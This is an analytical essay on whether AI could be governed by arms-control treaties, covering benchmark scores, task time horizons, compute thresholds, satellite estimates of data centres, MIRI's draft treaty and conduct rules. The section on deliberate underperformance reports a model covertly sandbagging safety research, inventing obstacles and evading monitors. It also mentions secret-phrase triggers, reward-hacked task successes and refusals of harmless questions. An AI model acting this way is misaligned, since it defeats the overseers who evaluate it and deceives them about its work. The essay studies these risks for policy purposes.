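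A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it is set to do. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. An inspector therefore could not assume that more reasoning always gives a higher score.

People already confuse these figures by accident. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. TNW had itself published the comparison. Governments accusing each other of a breach would have a motive to choose whichever figure suited them.

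A treaty could respond by fixing the test setup, much as New START fixed the number of warheads counted per bomber. The bomber rule was tolerable because both sides knew roughly how many weapons a bomber could carry, and that number changed slowly. A model's score in the standard setup doesn't show what it can do in another. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16%, would have complied with a treaty that capped standard ARC-AGI-3 scores at 40%, even though it could complete nearly the whole test with the Strands software.

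The tests also become obsolete quickly. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which of them is stronger. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force, even after negotiations had finished. The parties could adopt a harder test, but they would then have to negotiate a new ceiling, because scores on one test can't be converted into scores on another.

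Developers outside the large companies can also achieve high scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's best score on ARC-AGI-2, an older test, rose to 91.25% from 24.03% the year before. The winning entries are open source and run offline, so a state outside a treaty could download them.

Even a stable score would cover only a narrow set of skills. A state could train a model that plays puzzle games badly but is good at breaking into computer networks. Adding tests of military skills would help, but the parties would have to agree on the questions and on who could see them. If the inspected state saw them in advance, it could train its model to fail them. Otherwise, it would have to run a rival's secret questions on its own military systems or hand its model over to the rival.

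### Best and consistent performance

Treaty drafters would also have to decide whether a score should reflect what a model can do at its best or what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, measured the difference on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

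The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then used the six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

A small gap between models on single tries can become a large one when they must answer correctly 16 times in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. On 16 in a row, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70% on 16 in a row (0.978 to the power of 16). It scored higher because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it tended to get wrong every time.

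The gap was widest for the weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got at least one answer right in 98.8% of the groups but all 16 right in only 18.6%. Size and price were also imperfect guides to performance. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, although the margins of error overlap.

These results show that one model can have two very different scores, both accurate. They do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also have nothing to do with weapons.

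Each score matters for a different military purpose. An intruder can try to break into a network a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so a model's best performance matters most. A commander who relies on a model to tell military vehicles from ambulances needs it to be right every time. A ceiling on consistent performance would barely constrain the intruder, and it would perversely penalise states for making their weapons more reliable.

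### The length of task a model can complete

The most promising unit is probably the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. It expresses capability in hours of human work, so it remains meaningful when one set of tasks replaces another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent should complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the expert.

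METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half.

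The latest overall figures come from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered models from February and March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' best internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

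These figures are out of date, and METR can't easily replace them. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are long and hard enough. It also lists several models from 2026 that it has not measured, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it does not aim to cover every model. An evaluation typically takes one to two weeks.

Even for the models METR has measured, the uncertainty is too great for a legal limit. The range around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 61 hours, so if a treaty had set the ceiling at 20 hours, METR could not have established whether the leading models exceeded it. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which often means the agent found a way to get the score without doing the work.

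A ceiling in hours would also permit more than it seems to. If h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is an hour and a half, β is two thirds. The formula then gives a 20% chance of success on a task that takes an expert 96 hours, or twelve working days. That is well beyond the range where METR trusts the curve, but a model at a 12-hour ceiling would clearly still be useful for longer tasks.

A state could also run the model again whenever it failed. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would raise the chance of at least one success from 20% to about 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

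The time horizon also depends on the setup. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning first, and found a 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The study used different tasks from METR's, so the gap between three minutes and several hours is not due only to the missing reasoning. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A treaty partner could learn little from an average over software tasks about a model's skill at, say, planning a military operation.

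Finally, METR has changed the measure as it has learned more. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, which METR (2026) acknowledges slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. These changes are good scientific practice, but under a treaty either one could have put a party in breach even if its models had not changed.

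### Deliberate underperformance

Companies want high scores on public benchmarks, so they look hard for the setup that gets the best performance from a model. Under a treaty ceiling, an inspected state would instead want its model to look weak. It could submit an older version, limit the reasoning time or leave out the software that makes the model effective. It could also train the model to perform well only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

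Refusals would also lower the score. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its score for 16 correct answers in a row from 63.0% to 67.4%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell such refusals from a lack of skill, and the model's owner can train it to refuse less.

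Proving that an AI model is below a capability ceiling is a more basic problem than choosing a unit. A model that passes a test can do the task, but when a model fails, it may be incapable, or somebody may have chosen a poor setup or wanted it to fail. Tests therefore establish a minimum level of capability, whereas a party that wants to prove it is under a ceiling has to establish a maximum. Missile inspectors had an easier job because a missile with three re-entry vehicles under its nose cone could not perform like a missile with one.

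The model may also hold back without any instruction from its owner. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

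This is weaker evidence about treaty inspections than it may seem. OpenAI compared how well Astra worked on different kinds of research, and did not test whether it would hide a dangerous skill from an examiner. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It did not find the exact cause of Astra's drop, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially none.

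The comparison also suggests that inspectors could present the same task under several descriptions and look for differences in performance. But a model that held back under every description would show no difference. Inspectors would also need to keep the model from recognising the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was under evaluation, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

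### Developers' own thresholds

The best argument for capability limits is that AI companies already use something like them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and links them to safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

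In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of capability in its unreleased model Astra. The company suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*. In September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When OpenAI released the model, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its precautions included stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions.

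So a threshold defined in words, without any agreed unit, changed what a company did. Anthropic has comparable thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold when it judged, in November 2026, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

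However, crossing either company's threshold leads to stronger precautions, not a ban on the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after it reached the Critical level. Mowshowitz notes that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is also at that level, and that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for helping to improve AI itself. Companies accept such thresholds more readily than they would accept a ban on owning the model.

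The standard of proof would have to change as well. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, which is sensible when a false alarm results in some delay and extra security. Between rivals, that standard would let either side accuse the other almost at will, since nobody can rule out a hidden capability in a model they haven't examined. If the treaty required proof of danger instead, a state could keep a dangerous model as long as it avoided producing that proof.

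Companies also evaluate models they own, so their staff can test a model for weeks, change its setup and read its training records. A rival government would need similar access to reach its own conclusion, and it might use that access to copy the model or learn how to defeat it. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because an inspector would need to examine the military secret itself.

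Vague wording is another problem for a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that successful restraints have had clear lines between what is permitted and what is not. OpenAI's staff can settle among themselves how many systems count as "many" and which are "hardened", but two hostile governments would have to agree on these definitions, and each would know which reading favoured its own models.

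Complicated rules do not necessarily make a treaty unworkable. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the American–Soviet treaties, which had intricate rules but needed only two parties to agree and applied to building weapons in peacetime. Those rules covered objects that both sides could identify, though, and an AI agreement would probably need more than two parties.

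States could still adopt a weaker form of the companies' idea by agreeing that when a government judges that one of its own models has crossed a described capability threshold, it will secure the model more tightly and notify the others. A false alarm would then do little harm, and no state would have to prove that its model was weak. But each government would be reporting on itself, and could avoid these duties by not running the tests. Partly for this reason, many proposals use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do.

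## Limiting chips and computation instead of software

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips can be counted individually, cost around $30,000 each and fill buildings that are visible in satellite images. A treaty could therefore limit the number of chips, or the amount of computation they perform, without requiring agreement on what a model can do. This is the strongest case for a numerical limit on AI. Such a limit would help much less with cyber capabilities in general, because a person can write an exploit on a laptop.

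### Calculating training compute

Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. This is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI hardware. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a share of their theoretical speed, called their utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

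A ceiling on chips alone would limit how fast a party can train a model, but not how much computation it can use. A thousand of the same chips would also reach 10^25 operations, in about 290 days. To restrain the models themselves, a treaty has to cap the total computation for each training run.

Inspectors could also check that total using the model's size and the amount of training data, a cross-check that isn't possible with test scores. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If this figure disagrees with the one from the chips, somebody has misreported something.

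### Thresholds in law

Several laws already use compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

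California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training toward it. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

All three laws impose duties on companies that train models above the threshold, but none limits how many such models a company may train. This makes a rough measure tolerable, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork but doesn't lose the model, as it would under a ban.

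The thresholds also cover more models each year without anyone changing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 floating-point operations, and that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models had grown about fivefold a year.

### What an outsider can see

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about a rival's hardware from commercial satellite images and public sources. The paper is about a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

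AI chips give off a great deal of heat, so Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. They ruled out the northern part of the campus, where near-identical buildings had far fewer cooling towers. From the type, size and number of cooling units on four other buildings, they estimated that the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower suggested that a building was running, as did the coloured "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in images. They judged that three of the four buildings were in operation.

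Next they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to calculate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones would be inside. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest known in the world.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the central estimate implies that Horinger could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under four days, and the interval implies between two and eight. The estimate is precise enough to show that the site matters, but not to settle whether Huawei had broken a ceiling of 100,000. The comparison with Colossus 2 is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated later in November, lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for that site, which would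 reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

The images show cooling units. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, working out from these what chips are inside depends on sales estimates and a reported figure that about 76% of the racks in the area are full. Inspectors could remove much of this uncertainty by reading serial numbers inside the building, much as New START's inspectors could check each missile's identifier, but neither the images nor the serial numbers would show what the chips were doing.

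Like battleships, data centres are slow to build and hard to hide. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The largest sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chip production is even harder to hide. A handful of factories produce virtually all advanced AI chips, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt the development of more powerful AI.

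The same concentration makes it hard to agree on terms. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An equal ceiling would constrain the United States long before China, and a freeze would preserve the American lead. The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a similar imbalance through unequal ratios. Japan accepted 60% of the American allowance for capital ships, resented it, and left the naval treaty system in the 1930s.

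Chips are also much easier to move than battleships. In an October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be around 100,000 H100s, more than Epoch's central estimate for the whole of Horinger. Using them together would still require a large building with a great deal of power and cooling, but they would be very hard to find if they were scattered in small groups.

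### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether inspectors could police hardware like this. Baker compared how states had verified non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet weapons limits and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. (A record of known failures leaves out any cheating that nobody has discovered.)

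Early nuclear inspectors concentrated on the plants that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which pushed governments to strengthen the system considerably. This suggests that checking declared AI data centres will not be enough without some way of finding undeclared ones.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. Washington and Moscow both revealed the locations of their missile bases, and revealing the locations of data centres would be a smaller concession. Baker also roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for non-proliferation, as long as the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres.

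For the conclusion to hold, engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing the user's data or software. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand once there was political will to do so. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones.

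Baker offers less reassurance about secrecy than the missile-base comparison suggests. One AI data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the military, so inspectors could learn far more there than at a nuclear plant. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this is deep integration. Distinguishability is also poor, because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers. The monitoring methods Baker wants engineers to develop would have to overcome both problems, and could themselves expose secrets.

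Large training runs would nonetheless be difficult to hide from on-site inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, free to question employees and examine equipment. It compares an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison holds only for declared sites, where inspectors would be present.

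### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has worked out what an actual ceiling might look like. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can inspect for that directly, its *Article IV* limits training compute:

| Size of training run (operations) | Rule |
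|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance to a new international agency, which may refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

A developer in the middle band would hand over its training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. The agency's council could authorise larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

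The ceiling is severe, at a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that the largest training runs have probably passed. By the rule of thumb above, DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it about threefold in 2024. DeepMind's Chinchilla used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations and would have been allowed with prior approval.

Chips can perform arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a developer could make its total number of operations look smaller by choosing a favourable one. The draft treaty therefore requires developers to count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format they used, whichever is higher. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts against the lower limit of 10^23 operations.

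Any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared, continuously monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the agency had certified its destruction. If inspectors could not determine what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

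The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that a person could own without monitoring, would need about five years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be much use for a banned run. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

The draft also shows how small a cluster such a regime has to cover. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a single large server rack can exceed the limit. Inspectors might be able to monitor a few hundred giant sites, but 17 chips could be kept in so many places that random inspections would find little. The draft relies on chip sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence services and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

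The draft is openly provisional. MIRI's researchers write that they are not policymakers and that the numbers are guesses in need of further study.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling loses its effect

The most serious objection to any of these numbers is that better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed for a given result, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after t months a fixed ceiling permits models that would once have needed 2^(t/h) times as much compute. With the older, widely cited estimate that it halves every eight months, the factor after two years is 2^3, or eight.

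*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest review of the evidence, includes one estimate that the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and another that efficiency rises 3.22-fold a year. At the second rate, a fixed limit on computation would, after two years, permit capabilities that once took about ten times as much computation. Tadepalli notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude between sources.

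Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from 2026, counts all training compute, including compute for the later stages that turn a basic model into a useful one. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving every two months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

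Applied to MIRI's ceiling, these rates determine how long it would keep out a model that originally took 10^26:

| Estimate | Reduction in compute needed, per year | What a fixed ceiling permits after two years | Time until a 10^24 ceiling permits a former 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | 4× | 6.6 years |
| Older estimate, halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 8× | 4.4 years |
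| Tadepalli | 3.22× | 10× | 3.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6× | 36× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100× | 2 years |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60× | 3,600× | 1.1 years |

Small clusters would become more dangerous at the same pace. If that pace were tenfold a year, the 16 unmonitored chips that now need five years for a training run of 10^24 operations could get the same result in about 18 days by the end of the second year.

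All of these rates are very uncertain. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. There are often only a few such models, and Epoch AI notes that the method has produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold drop per year. The usual alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Such models tend to assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and one critic has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times too fast.

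Another weakness is that tests go out of date too soon to show a long trend. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Treaty drafters should therefore assume that a fixed ceiling loses most of its effect within a few years, without relying on any one figure.

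But a ceiling might slow the progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence that two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla. Both save more compute in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

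If most measured progress comes from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, then developers under a compute ceiling would no longer make much of that progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past breakthroughs that also suggests a ceiling would slow progress, because the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

This reply is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The experiments in the first study stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is a more convincing explanation. A limit on compute would do little to stop companies from improving their data.

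AI's growing role in research could also weaken a ceiling. Tadepalli mainly examines what would happen if AI systems took over more and more AI research while the stock of hardware and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of improvement rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

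A hardware freeze would create roughly the conditions Tadepalli assumed, so the result is a reason to doubt that capping chips is enough. But the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of either could slow progress further.

Estimates of efficiency gains based on past years may already be too low. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also doubled in pace, Tadepalli's figure of 3.22-fold a year would become about tenfold.

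The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling as efficiency improves, which requires a procedure for changing the number without renegotiating the treaty. MIRI's draft treaty includes such a procedure and also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction shifts the treaty from counting hardware towards supervising scientists' research, through interviews with researchers and checks on where they work.

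### Computation that a training limit misses

A ceiling on training does not limit how much computation people use to run a model afterward, so a party with more chips could often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer. The cost of running models is also falling, and *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on a range of tests had dropped by a factor of five to ten each year because of cheaper hardware, better software and competition.

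Barnett explains why this makes training the better place to intervene. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run a copy. Governments can concentrate on large sites to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. Once it has been trained, they have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, and no inspector can verify that the model's owner has deleted every copy. Large amounts of reasoning would still need large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring.

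Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the counting rule. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the original training compute. A negotiator could argue that the student's total should include the teacher's compute, since the student could not exist without it. But then a model trained with little compute, partly on text from a leading chatbot, would have the chatbot's enormous compute added to its total. This could affect many models trained on internet text, since much of that text now comes from chatbots.

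Developers can also divide a training run among many networked sites. If methods for distributed training improve enough, a group of individually permitted clusters could do the work of one that the treaty bans. MIRI's draft prohibits networking small clusters for this purpose and restricts research on the methods. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking intelligence agencies and internet providers to look for the traffic. Each of these measures would make the regime more intrusive, and Barnett expects that a capable adversary could evade some of them.

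### Limiting how companies use their chips

In November 2026 two proposals took a different approach. They would leave companies with their chips and count what the chips are used for.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Governments or the companies could then set limits, for example by capping AI research at 10% of a company's compute. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks the leading companies should slow down as soon as possible.

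The argument for capping research compute follows from the efficiency problem. If a rule only delays large training runs, researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime, and capabilities jump when the next run goes ahead. Rivals might also steal the improvements. Taking compute away from research slows the improvements. Lifland adds that almost any other restriction would need the same records, because a company could evade it by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

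Auditors would have to establish that the company used the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no hidden compute. The second task is the old problem of finding undeclared facilities.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company measures its computation in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and the company converts these hours into a common measure such as H100-equivalents. It logs each job with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and for jobs that run a model it records which model was used and how much text it processed.

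The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work means anything that helps make AI more capable, including safety research with that side effect. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. An outside auditor checks the result.

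In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. If it slows down, research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The company keeps its hardware and can earn more from it, which makes the offer easier to accept than a ceiling on chips.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. How much a company could hide depends on what the 6% refers to. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% for research could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admits. On a fleet the size of Colossus 2, 6% is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the estimate for Horinger.

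A cap on a share of computing power also permits growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a company's fleet grew at that rate, after about 16 months 20% of it would provide as much computing power as 66% of the original fleet. A lasting slowdown would need a limit on the absolute amount of computing power, or a share that shrinks over time.

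The classification would cause the most disputes. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot crisply define capabilities research, and say that the exact line matters little as long as no work outside it contributes much to capabilities. But deciding whether work contributes much is difficult. An internal coding assistant might spend the morning repairing a billing system and the afternoon speeding up a training run. Some customers also pay for a guarantee that the company will keep no record of their conversations, so an auditor can't read those conversations to confirm that the work came from outside. The company could also rent chips elsewhere or use another company's models for its own research.

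The company makes the first classification and has the most to gain from a generous one. An auditor with access to the code can challenge it, and a regulator could settle disagreements between companies in one country. Between rival states, the auditor would need access to each side's most valuable research to judge its purpose, and neither proposal explains why a government would allow that.

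## Writing rules about conduct instead of possession

A conduct rule lets a state keep its exploits, AI models and chips but restricts what it may do with them. The parties don't have to agree on a unit to count, so most of the problems with counting software disappear.

Futter (2020), in *What does cyber arms control look like*, argues that cyber weapons are too specialised, secret and intangible to control directly, and recommends that states declare certain targets or actions off limits instead. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, applies similar reasoning to a wider group of technologies that includes AI. Inspectors cannot count many of these technologies or detect them by satellite, so Péczeli would restrain only their most destabilising uses and let states go on competing.

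### The parts of a conduct rule

One of Péczeli's proposals concerns nuclear command systems, which carry warnings of an attack to a country's leaders and carry their orders to its forces. If hackers got into these systems during a crisis, the leaders might fire early for fear of losing their weapons, or act on false information. Péczeli therefore suggests that states promise not to launch any kind of cyber operation against each other's nuclear forces or command systems. Like other conduct rules, this promise has five parts:

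- who must obey: the states that make the promise
- which act: launching a cyber operation of any kind
- against which target: the other parties' nuclear forces and command systems
- with what effect or intent: none required
- with what exceptions: none

Small changes to these parts produce a very different rule. As it stands, a state breaks the promise as soon as it launches the operation, so the victim doesn't have to prove what the intruder intended. But this also bans spying on a rival's nuclear forces, which intelligence services badly want to do. Drafters could permit spying by covering only operations that disrupt a system. A government that found an intruder would then have to guess, possibly during a crisis, whether the intruder had come to read messages or to block them. Drafters would also need to define the targets carefully, since some warning satellites and communication links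 also serve conventional forces.

The promise would work the same way whether a party had ten exploits or ten thousand. Copying a tool or rewriting it in another language, as Sumner did with Bun, would make no difference. No inspector would need to see an exploit, so its owner could keep it secret.

A state's compliance with a conduct rule today is poor evidence of what it will do tomorrow, because it can obey the rule until it attacks. By contrast, a country that wants to exceed a limit on battleships has to build them first, which takes years and gives its rivals time to respond. Under a conduct rule, the victim of an attack also has to notice it, work out who was responsible and show that the rule covered it.

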